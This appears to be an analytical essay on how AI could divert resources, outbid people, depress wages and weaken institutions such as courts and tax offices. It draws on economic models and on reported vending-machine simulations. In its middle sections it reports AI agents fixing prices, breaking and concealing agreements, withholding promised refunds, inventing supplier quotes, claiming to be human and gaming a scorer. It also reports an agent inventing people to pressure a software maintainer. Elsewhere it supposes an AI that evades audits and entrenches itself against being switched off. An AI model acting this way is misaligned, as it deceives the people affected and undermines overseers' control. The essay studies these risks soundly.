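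Which effect is larger depends on how dangerous diversion is. More concentration raises diversion when e(A − b) is less than γℓ/(1 − ℓ) and lowers it when e(A − b) is greater. In the exercise with language models, γ is 0.1 and ℓ is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.15. The twelve central sets of answers all put e(A − b) below 0.04, well below the threshold, so the wage effect is larger and a central AI would divert more than separate ones. In the two scenarios where losses are most likely, the effect of the common risk is larger and a central AI would divert less.

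With Claude's first set of answers, separate AIs divert 2 per cent of capacity. Under the condition above, a single AI controlling all the firms would divert about 45 per cent, with everything else unchanged. If b₀ is a tenth as large, so that the gain from diversion falls off sooner, it would divert about 15 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because they rest on the same guesses. But they make Pinter's central case much less reassuring for a country with one AI, because that case assumes thousands of separate ones.

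The drain might also be hard to see. This calculation assumes that output depends only weakly on AI, so losing 45 per cent of computing lowers output by only about 6 per cent. A treasury could easily blame a shortfall of that size on bad harvests or a slow year for trade.

### What AI shopkeepers did with the money

Several experiments have let an AI run a shop, but none has put one in charge of thousands of firms. The most realistic of these is *Project Vend* (2025), which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI safety. An AI nicknamed Claudius sold snacks and other goods to Anthropic's staff. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

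For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to San Francisco, New York and London, and rarely had a week when it lost money. Claudius was still easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee stepped in. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, it offered that person a guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal did more damage. Futurism describes how an AI that started there with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

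The money went to customers who asked nicely or lied. Claudius got nothing from it that it could be said to want, so none of this was diversion. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. The remedy is better tools and training, which seem to have worked in the second phase.

AI models have behaved less innocently in simulated tests. Andon Labs built a simulated vending business to test whether an AI could keep doing a simple job for a long time. In the original test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), models often got worse over a run, although each step was easy. A second version covers a full simulated year. According to Epoch AI, it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and a model's score is its average bank balance at the end of five runs. The AI is told to do whatever it takes to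 maximise that balance.

Models soon became good at this, and some became ruthless. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, against $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. Claude promised a refund to a customer who had bought an out-of-date chocolate bar, then decided not to pay it on the grounds that "every dollar matters". It also fixed the price of bottled water with a rival.

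Behaviour varied across the next few models. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. It still joined price cartels, but less often. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported a return to worse behaviour. Claude Fable 5 invented a cheaper quote when dealing with a supplier, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

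In July, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, run competing machines for a simulated year and email one another under false names. Playing alone, Opus 5 turned $500 into about $11,200. TechFeed gives the results against competitors:

| Model | Final balance | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
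| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of the first betrayal. Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50. Sol persuaded the other two to sell for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 broke an agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing about it for a week. Opus 5 also set itself up as a wholesaler without being told to, and offered rivals discounts if they followed its retail prices.

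Customers fared badly with Opus 5 too. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model paid them just $8.54 in refunds over six competitive runs. The model noted at one point that price-fixing could break US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

Some of this was good for buyers. Three sellers who cannot trust one another end up competing on price, and a country with a single freight AI would lack that protection. A model can also do well without these tactics. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by Sam Altman that GPT-5.5 won with clean methods while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds, though Altman has an obvious interest in saying so because he heads OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5.

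How much the simulations show is somewhat disputed. TechFeed notes that Anthropic released Opus 5 five days before Andon Labs published these results, and reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The models may have treated the simulations as a game in which bluffing a competitor is part of playing. Petersson of Andon Labs answers that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can similarly tell a test from real business.

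Even taken at face value, the misconduct was closer to extraction on the owner's behalf than to diversion in Pinter's sense. The AI had orders to make money, and what it made went to the owner's account, while suppliers, customers and rivals bore the cost. This supports the premise that an AI may give very little weight to people outside its task, at least when its instructions push it that way. It is much weaker evidence about whether the AI would also cheat the owner.

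Vending-Bench could hardly have caught an AI diverting resources to its own ends, because its only score is the bank balance and the AI shopkeeper has nothing else it might prefer to spend money on. Most newer tests of this kind have the same limitation, since they also judge a business mainly by what it earns. *AutoVend* (2026) comes a little closer to a centralised AI, with one agent in charge of 20 sites that share a warehouse, where every visit to a site costs money. A test for diversion would have to offer the agent a second score that the owner did not care about, such as the accuracy of its own sales forecasts, and then track whether the agent spent the owner's money on raising it. The closest evidence so far comes from accidents, such as the agents that used OpenAI's computing to work out how a scorer worked.

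### What checking can achieve

Pinter's remedy is verification, in which owners pay for checks that make the proxy score harder to earn. The software company, for example, might use hidden tests that a program passes only if it does what customers need. In the model, each extra unit of checking lowers ψ by the same proportion but costs more than the last.

Checking reduces diversion, but more of it is not always better for people. When every firm checks more, useful production grows and wages rise, which cuts into the profit that each owner expected from better control. Owners would spend slightly too much on checking if there were no common risk, and when there is one, the extra safety may or may not be worth the cost. The gain is clearer if all firms move a little of their spending from computing to checking. They then make better use of the computing they have, which makes up for having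 less of it, while diversion and the risk of a common loss both fall.

The checking that firms choose to do may still let an AI divert a large share of capacity. In one of Pinter's examples, firms spend about 27 per cent of their AI budget on verification, which more than halves ψ, but the AI still diverts 37 per cent of capacity. As before, the inputs are invented.

The weakest assumption is that checks work on an AI with a motive to evade them. In the model, the owner knows exactly what the AI values, and the AI never learns to fool the tests. Pinter leaves to future research the case of an AI that has better information than its owner. The freight AI has that advantage because it keeps the procurement records an auditor would ask for.

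Project Vend offers some evidence on supervision, although its overseers were guarding against foolishness rather than theft. Anthropic gave Claudius, the AI running the shop, a boss called Seymour Cash, another AI, to enforce financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But Cash approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. On some nights the two AIs also wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic attributes Cash's leniency to the two sharing an underlying model, and so many of the same blind spots.

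Requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price helped more, and its quotes became higher and more realistic. A similar rule for the freight AI would be to measure the data centre's electricity use on a meter that the AI does not control, and compare it with what the timetables need. That would work only while the ministry still employed someone who knew how much electricity the timetables need.

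## Whether people could be outbid for land, energy and income

An independent meter could catch the freight AI using electricity it had no right to, but wouldn't help if the AI had paid for all of it. Suppose the AI stops overcharging hauliers and diverting the state's computers, and instead sells forecasts to foreign shipping lines. It spends the money on electricity, farmland and engineers at the market price. Nothing is stolen, the sellers are willing, and some of them become rich, but a tenant farmer has to leave when the landlord sells the land.

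### Two populations living off the same land

Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and work, and machines as objects that people own. The economist Anton Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treated the two alike. Both absorb resources to maintain, improve and multiply themselves, and both supply work. People absorb food and housing, while machines absorb electricity and spare parts. Each population changes from one year to the next by the same rule:

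N′ = G(x) · N

- N is the size of the population this year, and N′ is its size next year.
- x is the amount of resources that each member absorbs.
- G is the growth factor that this amount allows. It is 1 at subsistence, where a population only just maintains itself, and higher when each member absorbs more.

For example, 100 machines become 120 after a year and 144 after two if each absorbs enough for a G of 1.2. Korinek measures both populations by how much work they can do, so upgrading a machine also counts as growth.

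Output depends on human work, machine work and resources that nobody can make more of, such as land. As the numbers of people and machines grow, there is less land for each. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would keep pulling most people back to subsistence, and Korinek calls the modern version a Malthusian race. In Malthus's account, hunger eventually slows population growth, which leaves more land for each survivor. Machines that do the same work for less upkeep could prevent this recovery, because they can keep multiplying when wages are too low for people to live on.

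Machines can also help people. In a simple version of the model, human and machine work are interchangeable. The land can then support more people with machines than without them if

(1 − α) × work per unit of machine upkeep > work per unit of human upkeep

where α is the share of output that goes to the owners of the land. If α is 0.4, machines have to do at least 1.67 times as much work as people for the same upkeep. Below that level, each machine absorbs more than it adds.

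Once machines are this productive, who benefits depends on ownership. In the best outcome for people, machines absorb only what they need to keep running, and people receive their own wages plus all the rent from the land. Korinek notes that people could own the machines in this case, or the machines could be free but own nothing ("emancipated but broke"). At the other extreme, machines collect the rent, and people are free but own nothing. The economy still works in that case because machines produce goods for other machines, so firms will not always need human customers.

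*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) describes how machines can lawfully gain a larger share of resources because they start with some property, are more productive than people or save more patiently. They can also take resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force.

Korinek finds that if machine productivity keeps growing, the value of human work and the human population both shrink towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

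1. People keep all the rent because AIs have no property rights.
2. AIs have no use for the scarce resources that go into what people consume.
3. AIs can't do without some good that takes human labour to make.

In the example country, the second condition fails because both the AI and households need electricity. The third holds for now because the data centres need engineers, but it will fail if the AI learns to do their work. People's safety would then depend on the first condition.

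These results are theoretical, and Korinek did not fit the model to data. The model's account of humans also fits modern life badly, because people in rich countries tend to have fewer children than people in poor ones. But there is still a subsistence level, because people who can't afford food will die. Korinek saw hints of the race in the economy of 2018, including rising wages for programmers and rising land prices in Silicon Valley. These are weak evidence, because competition between human-run companies and limits on building could explain them just as well.

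### An illustration with energy

In this invented example, a country's energy supply starts at 100 units and grows by 3 per cent a year. An AI uses 10 units at first, and its use grows by 20 per cent a year. The fourth column of the table shows how much energy remains for people if the AI's demand is always met.

| Year | Supply | AI's use | Left for people | Left for people if prices adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
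| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 116 | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| 10 | 134 | 62 | 72 | 89 |
| 15 | 156 | 154 | 2 | 74 |

For the first five years, people have slightly more energy than they started with, so a government that watched only their consumption would see no problem. By the fifteenth year they have almost none, and in the sixteenth the AI's demand would exceed the whole supply.

In a real market the price would rise long before that. The last column assumes that the AI's spending on energy, rather than its use, grows by 20 per cent a year, that people's spending grows by 3 per cent, and that everyone pays the same price. By the fifteenth year the price has nearly doubled, and people still have 74 units. But their share keeps shrinking as long as the AI's spending grows faster than theirs, and by the thirtieth year they have about 20.

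Higher prices would also encourage investment in power stations. If supply grew by 8 per cent a year instead of 3, the AI's energy use on its original path would not exceed supply until the twenty-second year. Investment can increase the supply of energy more easily than the supply of land, because the amount of flat ground beside a port, for example, is fixed.

The government could also ration energy. If it reserved 90 units for people, the AI would get only 44 in the tenth year, when its demand would be 62. Korinek's remedies include a similar measure, reserving some property rights for humans, as well as guaranteeing a subsistence income and steering technology in a better direction.

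The effect of higher prices depends on who owns the power stations. In the fifteenth year of the version with prices, the AI spends 154 on energy and people spend 140. If people own the power stations, they receive the AI's 154 and can use it to bid for more energy, but if the AI owns them, it receives the people's 140. On a smaller scale, the landlord likewise gains from the bid that ruins the tenant farmer.

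Today's figures are much lower than those the example starts from. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and that their use had been growing by about 12 per cent a year. At that rate, with total supply growing by 3 per cent a year, they would take about fifty years to use all the world's electricity, though their growth is unlikely to continue for that long.

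Investment has grown quickly too. An article from the Darden School of Business put technology companies' spending on server farms at $20 billion in 2018. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet can each now spend more than that in three months on capital projects, largely data centres. Today's demand may raise some households' bills, but it comes from human-owned firms that expect people to pay for the results, not from an AI bidding on its own behalf.

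### Why useful work might not pay a living wage

People could keep up with rising prices if their wages rose too. The usual argument that the AI would keep hiring them is comparative advantage, which Thompson also relied on. Suppose an hour of computing lets the AI design 20 circuit boards or complete 40 customs forms. A clerk can complete four forms an hour and can't design boards at all. The AI is better at both jobs, but completing four forms itself would mean designing two fewer boards. It therefore gains by paying the clerk anything less than the value of those two boards for an hour's work.

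The same calculation limits the clerk's wage. The AI can do four forms in a tenth of an hour, so it will never pay more for them than that computing time costs. If an hour of computing costs £200, the clerk can earn up to £20 an hour. If the cost falls to £10, the clerk can earn at most £1. Both sides still gain from the trade, because £1 is better than nothing and the AI saves computing time.

The theory of comparative advantage does not rule out people being outbid for land, energy and income. When Pethokoukis (2022) raised the theory as an objection in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek replied that it shows trade can benefit both sides, but not that the terms will be good enough for people to live on. He also expects poorer countries to be more vulnerable, because their comparative advantage is in labour, and the price of labour would fall relative to everything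 they import.

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people would keep well-paid jobs because something, perhaps chip manufacturing, will always limit how much AI there can be and so keep computing expensive. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of a radiologist who handles the cases that need most judgement, because the computing needed for them could diagnose thousands of other scans instead. But it accepts that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't settle who gets the gains from trade. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* finds Smith's account of the theory sound but objects to extending it to a world where AIs are better than people at everything.

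Smith's argument is reasonable as long as chips are scarce and AIs have better uses for them, but it is less informative about what the wage will buy. A clerk earning £20 an hour could still go hungry if the AI had bid up rents and the price of bread.

*Comparative advantage and AI* also argues that the theory assumes both traders could leave each other alone. A farmer who owns a field can refuse a bad offer and eat the crop, but a clerk in a rented flat has to take whatever the AI pays. As the AI buys more land, fewer people can refuse its offers.

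*On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses. We still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one. The comparison leaves out that people, unlike horses, can vote and own shares.

Matthew Barnett, who expects AIs to trade peacefully, is nevertheless pessimistic about wages. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. A worker's wage in a competitive market is what one more worker adds to output. In a standard model that includes land, this is

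wage = a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. AGI counts as extra labour, so building more of it raises L.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1 (Barnett gives no values). If labour grows tenfold while everything else stays the same, wages fall by about 60 per cent. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only about 21 per cent, because the supply of land is still fixed. A thousandfold increase in both would halve wages, and technology would have to double output from the same inputs to offset that.

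Barnett thinks that AGI would also do research, so technology could improve this much for many years and wages might rise at first. But he doubts that this can last forever. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the scarcity of land and energy would push wages down again. In the past, wages could not stay below what people needed to survive, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce. With AGI, wages could keep falling until they reached the cost of running a machine.

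He guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and about two in three within 100. He stresses that this is a claim about wages, not welfare, since people could live on dividends, benefits or charity.

### How far automation can go before wages fall

Wages could fall even if there were still some tasks that only people could do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks that take different amounts of computing to automate. As computing improves, machines can take over harder tasks. The economy needs all the tasks, so more of one is a poor substitute for another.

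At first, automation raises wages. Machines do the easy tasks cheaply, and workers concentrate on the rest, where they are scarce. Later, too many workers are competing for too few tasks, and wages fall. Eventually there are more workers than the human-only tasks can use, and some have to compete directly with machines. A worker then earns no more than a machine that does the same job. If K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, an economy reaches this stage when the share of tasks that machines can do is

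(K/L) / (1 + K/L)

The threshold is one half when there are equal amounts of capital and labour, and about 91 per cent when there is ten times as much capital as labour. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with that much capital, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. From about 83 per cent of tasks onwards, wages fall by roughly 85 per cent. Wages rise and collapse in a similar way in Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model.

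More capital raises the threshold, so the result depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Case | What machines learn to do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
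| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The table's dates for AGI come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the table is not a forecast. Adding a fixed resource such as minerals to the model makes the outlook worse. If a tenth of output goes to that resource, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual. After about 25 years, workers are no longer scarcer than machines.

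A society could choose to keep some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages rising even after machines can do everything. In their model the typical household also owns the machines, so it gets richer overall even when its wages collapse, but people who own nothing would be poor.

### What people value and what they own

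In *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the claim that market forces will drive people to cede control to AI. He argues that the economy is ultimately about what humans value. People value many things, such as gold, because other people value them. He expects AI to change what people value so much that ideas like productivity and GDP may stop making sense. He still worries that concentrated power, held by a few organisations or by AI itself, could be the "default path", but he thinks people can choose differently.

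People could keep paying each other for music, sport and company however good the machines became, but they would still need food, and growing it takes land and energy that the AI would also be bidding for. A singer or a football coach could buy bread with what they earned only if farmers and landowners accepted their money over the AI's offer. Unless people owned most of the land and capital, their preferences would guide only the part of the economy they could pay for.

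People may also have value to AI-run businesses as checkers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes them as verifiers of last resort, because someone may be liable for AI work that nobody has checked. People can also use their experience of living in the physical world to specify what they want AI agents to do. The paper calls this advantage "strictly provisional", because agents are learning to simulate that world. The freight AI would hire checkers only while it feared being sued or needed their signatures.

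Taxes could support people whose work no longer paid. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, found that under plausible conditions a government could use taxes that didn't discourage production to compensate people who lost out, even if machines came to dominate labour. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes once wages are small but people are still the main consumers. They also recommend taxing rents heavily, because a tax on the value of unimproved land doesn't reduce the amount of land. In terms of Korinek's earlier model, such a tax would let people collect the rent without owning the land.

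The alternative is to give people capital directly. A sovereign wealth fund could buy shares in AI companies for the public, or every citizen could receive shares. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal for an equity tax that would make the public part-owners of generative AI companies. Shares pay little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if it transforms the economy, so nobody has to predict which will happen.

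However, shares are useful only if the owners can make the company pay dividends. Korinek noted in 2018 that shareholders had very limited control over the big technology companies, which he saw as forerunners of artificial agents. If the freight AI ran a company on the public's behalf, it could report every year that the best use of the profits was another data centre. Citizens would own more on paper but receive no income from their shares.

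### If the AI has money of its own

Paper ownership would not help people if the AI owned the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood also consider this case, in which most ordinary taxes would fail. The AI would earn no wage to tax, and a tax on human consumption would not cover the electricity it bought for its own purposes. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they add that AI-run companies might reinvest most of their surplus and so show little taxable profit. They describe this as hypothetical. They also disclose that Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic.

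Their solution is to tax the AI's capital directly. Each year the AI produces output, spends some of it on its own goals and reinvests the rest after tax. People live entirely on the tax. A high rate gives them more now, but leaves less capital to tax later. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, and find that the best rate is

τ = 1 − β

where τ (tau) is the tax rate and β is people's discount factor. With a β of 0.96, the rate is 4 per cent.

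Suppose the AI starts the year with 100 units of capital and ends it with 125. It spends 5 on its own goals, leaving 120. The government takes 4 per cent of this, or 4.8, so the AI starts the next year with 115.2. The AI's capital and people's income then both grow by about 15 per cent a year. A 50 per cent tax would bring in 60 in the first year, but capital and income would then shrink by 40 per cent a year. The best rate depends on people's preferences, and Korinek and Lockwood get about 11 per cent under a different assumption about those preferences.

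This reverses Olson's account of the settled bandit, because people live off the AI and leave it enough to keep producing. But the result depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the AI pays the tax, which is doubtful for a system that already moves the state's money. The second is that output depends only on capital, with no land or other fixed resource, so the AI can grow forever without raising the price of food. A country that feared being outbid for farmland would probably want a tax above 4 per cent, even if that reduced its future income.

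Arbel and colleagues propose corporations owned by humans and run by AIs, which would give AIs a lawful way to handle property. An algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", could hold assets, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A public registry could record what each AI may do on the corporation's behalf, such as spend up to $10,000. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AIs to use A-corps for significant dealings with the public. The closest precedents are laws in Wyoming and Tennessee that recognise organisations governed by software.

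They also consider the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate so much that AIs ended up controlling much of the economy. They reply that without A-corps, the gains from automation could well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, either to people who had lost their jobs or to everyone. Such taxes might do less damage than taxes on people, because an AI may have no leisure to choose over work. Voters could ban AIs from critical sectors, let an A-corp grow only as it earned a record of trustworthiness, or require variety in how developers train AIs, so that the AIs don't all have the same goals.

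A-corps formally satisfy Korinek's first condition, because humans own everything. But Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might want to keep a productive AI motivated by letting it use some of the corporation's assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary. If the AI could save this salary, it would begin to accumulate capital. Suppose AIs control 1 per cent of all capital in this way, and their holdings grow by 8 per cent a year while people's grow by 3 per cent. AIs would hold as much capital as people after about 97 years, or after about 30 if their holdings grew by 20 per cent a year.

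Using A-corps has advantages over letting AIs gather resources out of sight. A court could confiscate an A-corp's assets or close it down, and the corporation would have to pay for harm it caused, which would give it a reason to keep hiring human checkers. Arbel and colleagues also expect there to be many A-corps that benefit from trade and would help stop any that broke the rules. That protection would disappear if a single AI ran most of them. The other safeguards depend on the state, which could tax A-corps only if its inspectors could understand their accounts.

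## How courts, tax offices and other institutions could be weakened

A tax inspector needs years of training to understand a corporation's accounts. Older colleagues teach her where companies tend to hide profits, and a court backs her when a company refuses to open its books. The remedies for being outbid, such as taxing the AI's capital or reserving energy for households, depend on tax offices and courts that still work this well.

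In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) distinguish an institution from an organisation. A particular court is an organisation, with a building, a budget and judges. The institution is the rules and shared expectations that make courts behave like courts. People inside courts learn these from one another, and people outside rely on them. A court can keep its building and judges and still lose many of these rules and expectations, for instance if companies stop expecting anyone to enforce its rulings.

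### What an economy gets from its institutions

A haulier who delivers gravel today and gets paid in sixty days is extending credit to a stranger. He can do this because a court would make the buyer pay. Very few buyers end up in court, because most of them also expect that it would make them pay.

Institutions also correct errors, including their own. Hartzog and Silbey mention 30,000 Dutch parents who were wrongly accused of welfare fraud because of an algorithm. The Dutch tax authority pursued such families for years, until journalists, lawyers and members of parliament exposed the facts. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. People outside the tax authority got the error corrected, though very late, because they could demand its files and make ministers answer for them.

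The third service is the peaceful transfer of power. A minister who loses an election hands over the treasury partly because she expects the votes to be counted fairly next time. Without that expectation, each side has a reason to hold on to office by any means, and investors have one to leave.

The skills that institutions depend on can be depleted like any other resource. Inspectors keep their judgement by using it, and they pass it on by working beside newcomers. If they stop practising, their skill fades, and what remains is lost when they retire, even though the rules are still in force.

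### Dependence on the AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how an economy could come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that it should. Competition pushes organisations into relying on AI, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account. AI-run operations then move so fast that only more AI can keep up, and people hand over larger decisions. Eventually people lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and switching the AI off becomes as disruptive as shutting down the power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues give no data for this argument.

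Suppose the ministries in the example country began with 1,000 people who could book freight, choose suppliers or manage cash without the AI. A tenth of those remaining leave each year, and the ministries train nobody to replace them. After five years 590 remain, and after nine years 387. If a poor but workable service needs 400 people, then in the ninth year parliament loses the option of switching the AI off. Nothing draws attention to the loss, because deliveries still arrive on time.

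As the government comes to depend on the AI, switching it off becomes more expensive, so the AI can take more without being switched off. Suppose parliament would switch it off if this saved more over five years than it cost. If switching off costs £5 billion, the AI can safely take just under £1 billion a year, and if the cost rises to £20 billion, it can take almost £4 billion a year. The AI doesn't have to cause this dependence, since ministers cut staff to save money anyway, but it could speed this up by redesigning paperwork so that only an AI can complete it.

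The best measurements of skill loss come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The clinics used the AI only on some dates, and the researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before it arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

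Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

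*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study. It warns that the season, a longer-term trend or a different mix of patients could also explain the result, because the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

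| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse once the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a small loss, but not with one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted ratio was 0.69. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths and used different AI systems. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

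Skill loss from working with AI is therefore possible but far from certain. The evidence also concerns a milder case than the freight ministry's, since all these doctors kept examining patients. A dispatcher who hasn't assigned a load for nine years has presumably lost more skill. But the argument about dependence relies more on people who never learned the job than on those whose skills have faded.

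### Influence that money can buy

A rich company can legally get favourable rules by giving politicians accurate but selective information, paying for research that is likely to reach a convenient conclusion, or wearing its opponents out in court. An AI that controlled most of a country's resources could use the same methods, while the people in charge became figureheads.

The freight AI could influence parliament without breaking any law. It might begin by sending the transport committee a report. The report correctly states that each day of audits delays 4,000 deliveries, but leaves out the £30 million that last year's audits recovered. Next, the AI pays for university posts in logistics. It gives its data quickly to researchers whose work it finds useful, while others wait months. The committee then considers a bill to cap freight charges, but the only detailed forecasts come from the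 AI and the only independent experts built their careers on its data, and the bill fails.

Companies have already done much of this. In the 1960s, an American sugar industry group paid Harvard scientists to write a review that played down sugar's role in heart disease and blamed fat. A leading medical journal published it without disclosing the funding, which became widely known only in 2016.

Money doesn't reliably win political fights, though. The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success, partly because well-funded lobbies often opposed one another. They also found that the existing policy usually survived. Neither finding is reassuring for the example country. Banks, port operators and chipmakers would normally lobby against each other, but with one AI directing most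 of their business, they would all ask for the same thing. The existing arrangement also suits the freight AI, so it only has to prevent change.

No AI is known to have bought influence over a government for its own purposes. The closest case is a small one, in which a Mythos 5 agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer into approving its code.

### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

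Taxing the AI's capital could keep people alive after their wages had collapsed, but it would also make the government less dependent on taxes from its citizens. Suppose that wages and household spending provide 80 per cent of the example country's revenue today, and the freight AI's operations provide 60 per cent of it twenty years later. A tax strike by citizens would then threaten at most 40 per cent of revenue, half of what it would threaten today, so citizens would have less power to influence the government by refusing to pay.

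The government depends on the AI for most of its budget and so can't risk offending it. A finance minister would put that money at risk by ordering an audit of the AI, but would risk very little by ignoring the hauliers. Kulveit and colleagues compared this to states that live on oil, which political scientists have argued about for decades.

Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. His explanations included that oil revenue lets governments keep taxes low, which weakens people's demand for a say, and fund patronage and security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse cause and effect, since a country with weak institutions may develop few industries besides oil. They followed countries over time, using data from as early as 1800, and found no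 general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that foreign companies took much of the oil profit for most of that period. They found that after governments gained control of it in the 1970s, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

Like Norway, Botswana has remained a democracy on such income. It relies largely on diamonds and has held regular elections since independence in 1966. When its governing party lost for the first time, in 2024, the president handed over power peacefully. The term "resource curse" is therefore too broad, since revenue that doesn't depend on citizens seems to help rulers who are already unaccountable stay that way but doesn't reliably bring down a working democracy.

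An experiment in Indonesia provides some direct evidence on the part of the argument that concerns taxpayers. The political scientist Laura Paler led some people to think of their district's money as taxes they had paid and others to think of it as a windfall. The first group was more willing to monitor how the government spent it.

Norway's good record is only partly reassuring, because other checks might have weakened too by the time a country lived on AI revenue. The freight AI would also be a more difficult source of revenue than an oilfield, because it could slow its payments until a minister dropped an inquiry, and blame the delay on a software fault.

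### More cases than anyone can judge

AI can draft a complaint in a minute, but a judge may need a day to decide it. Suppose a court can decide 10,000 cases a year and receives 9,500. If AI drafting raises filings by 30 per cent, to 12,350, the backlog grows by 2,350 cases a year. After five years, 11,750 cases are waiting, and a new one waits about 14 months.

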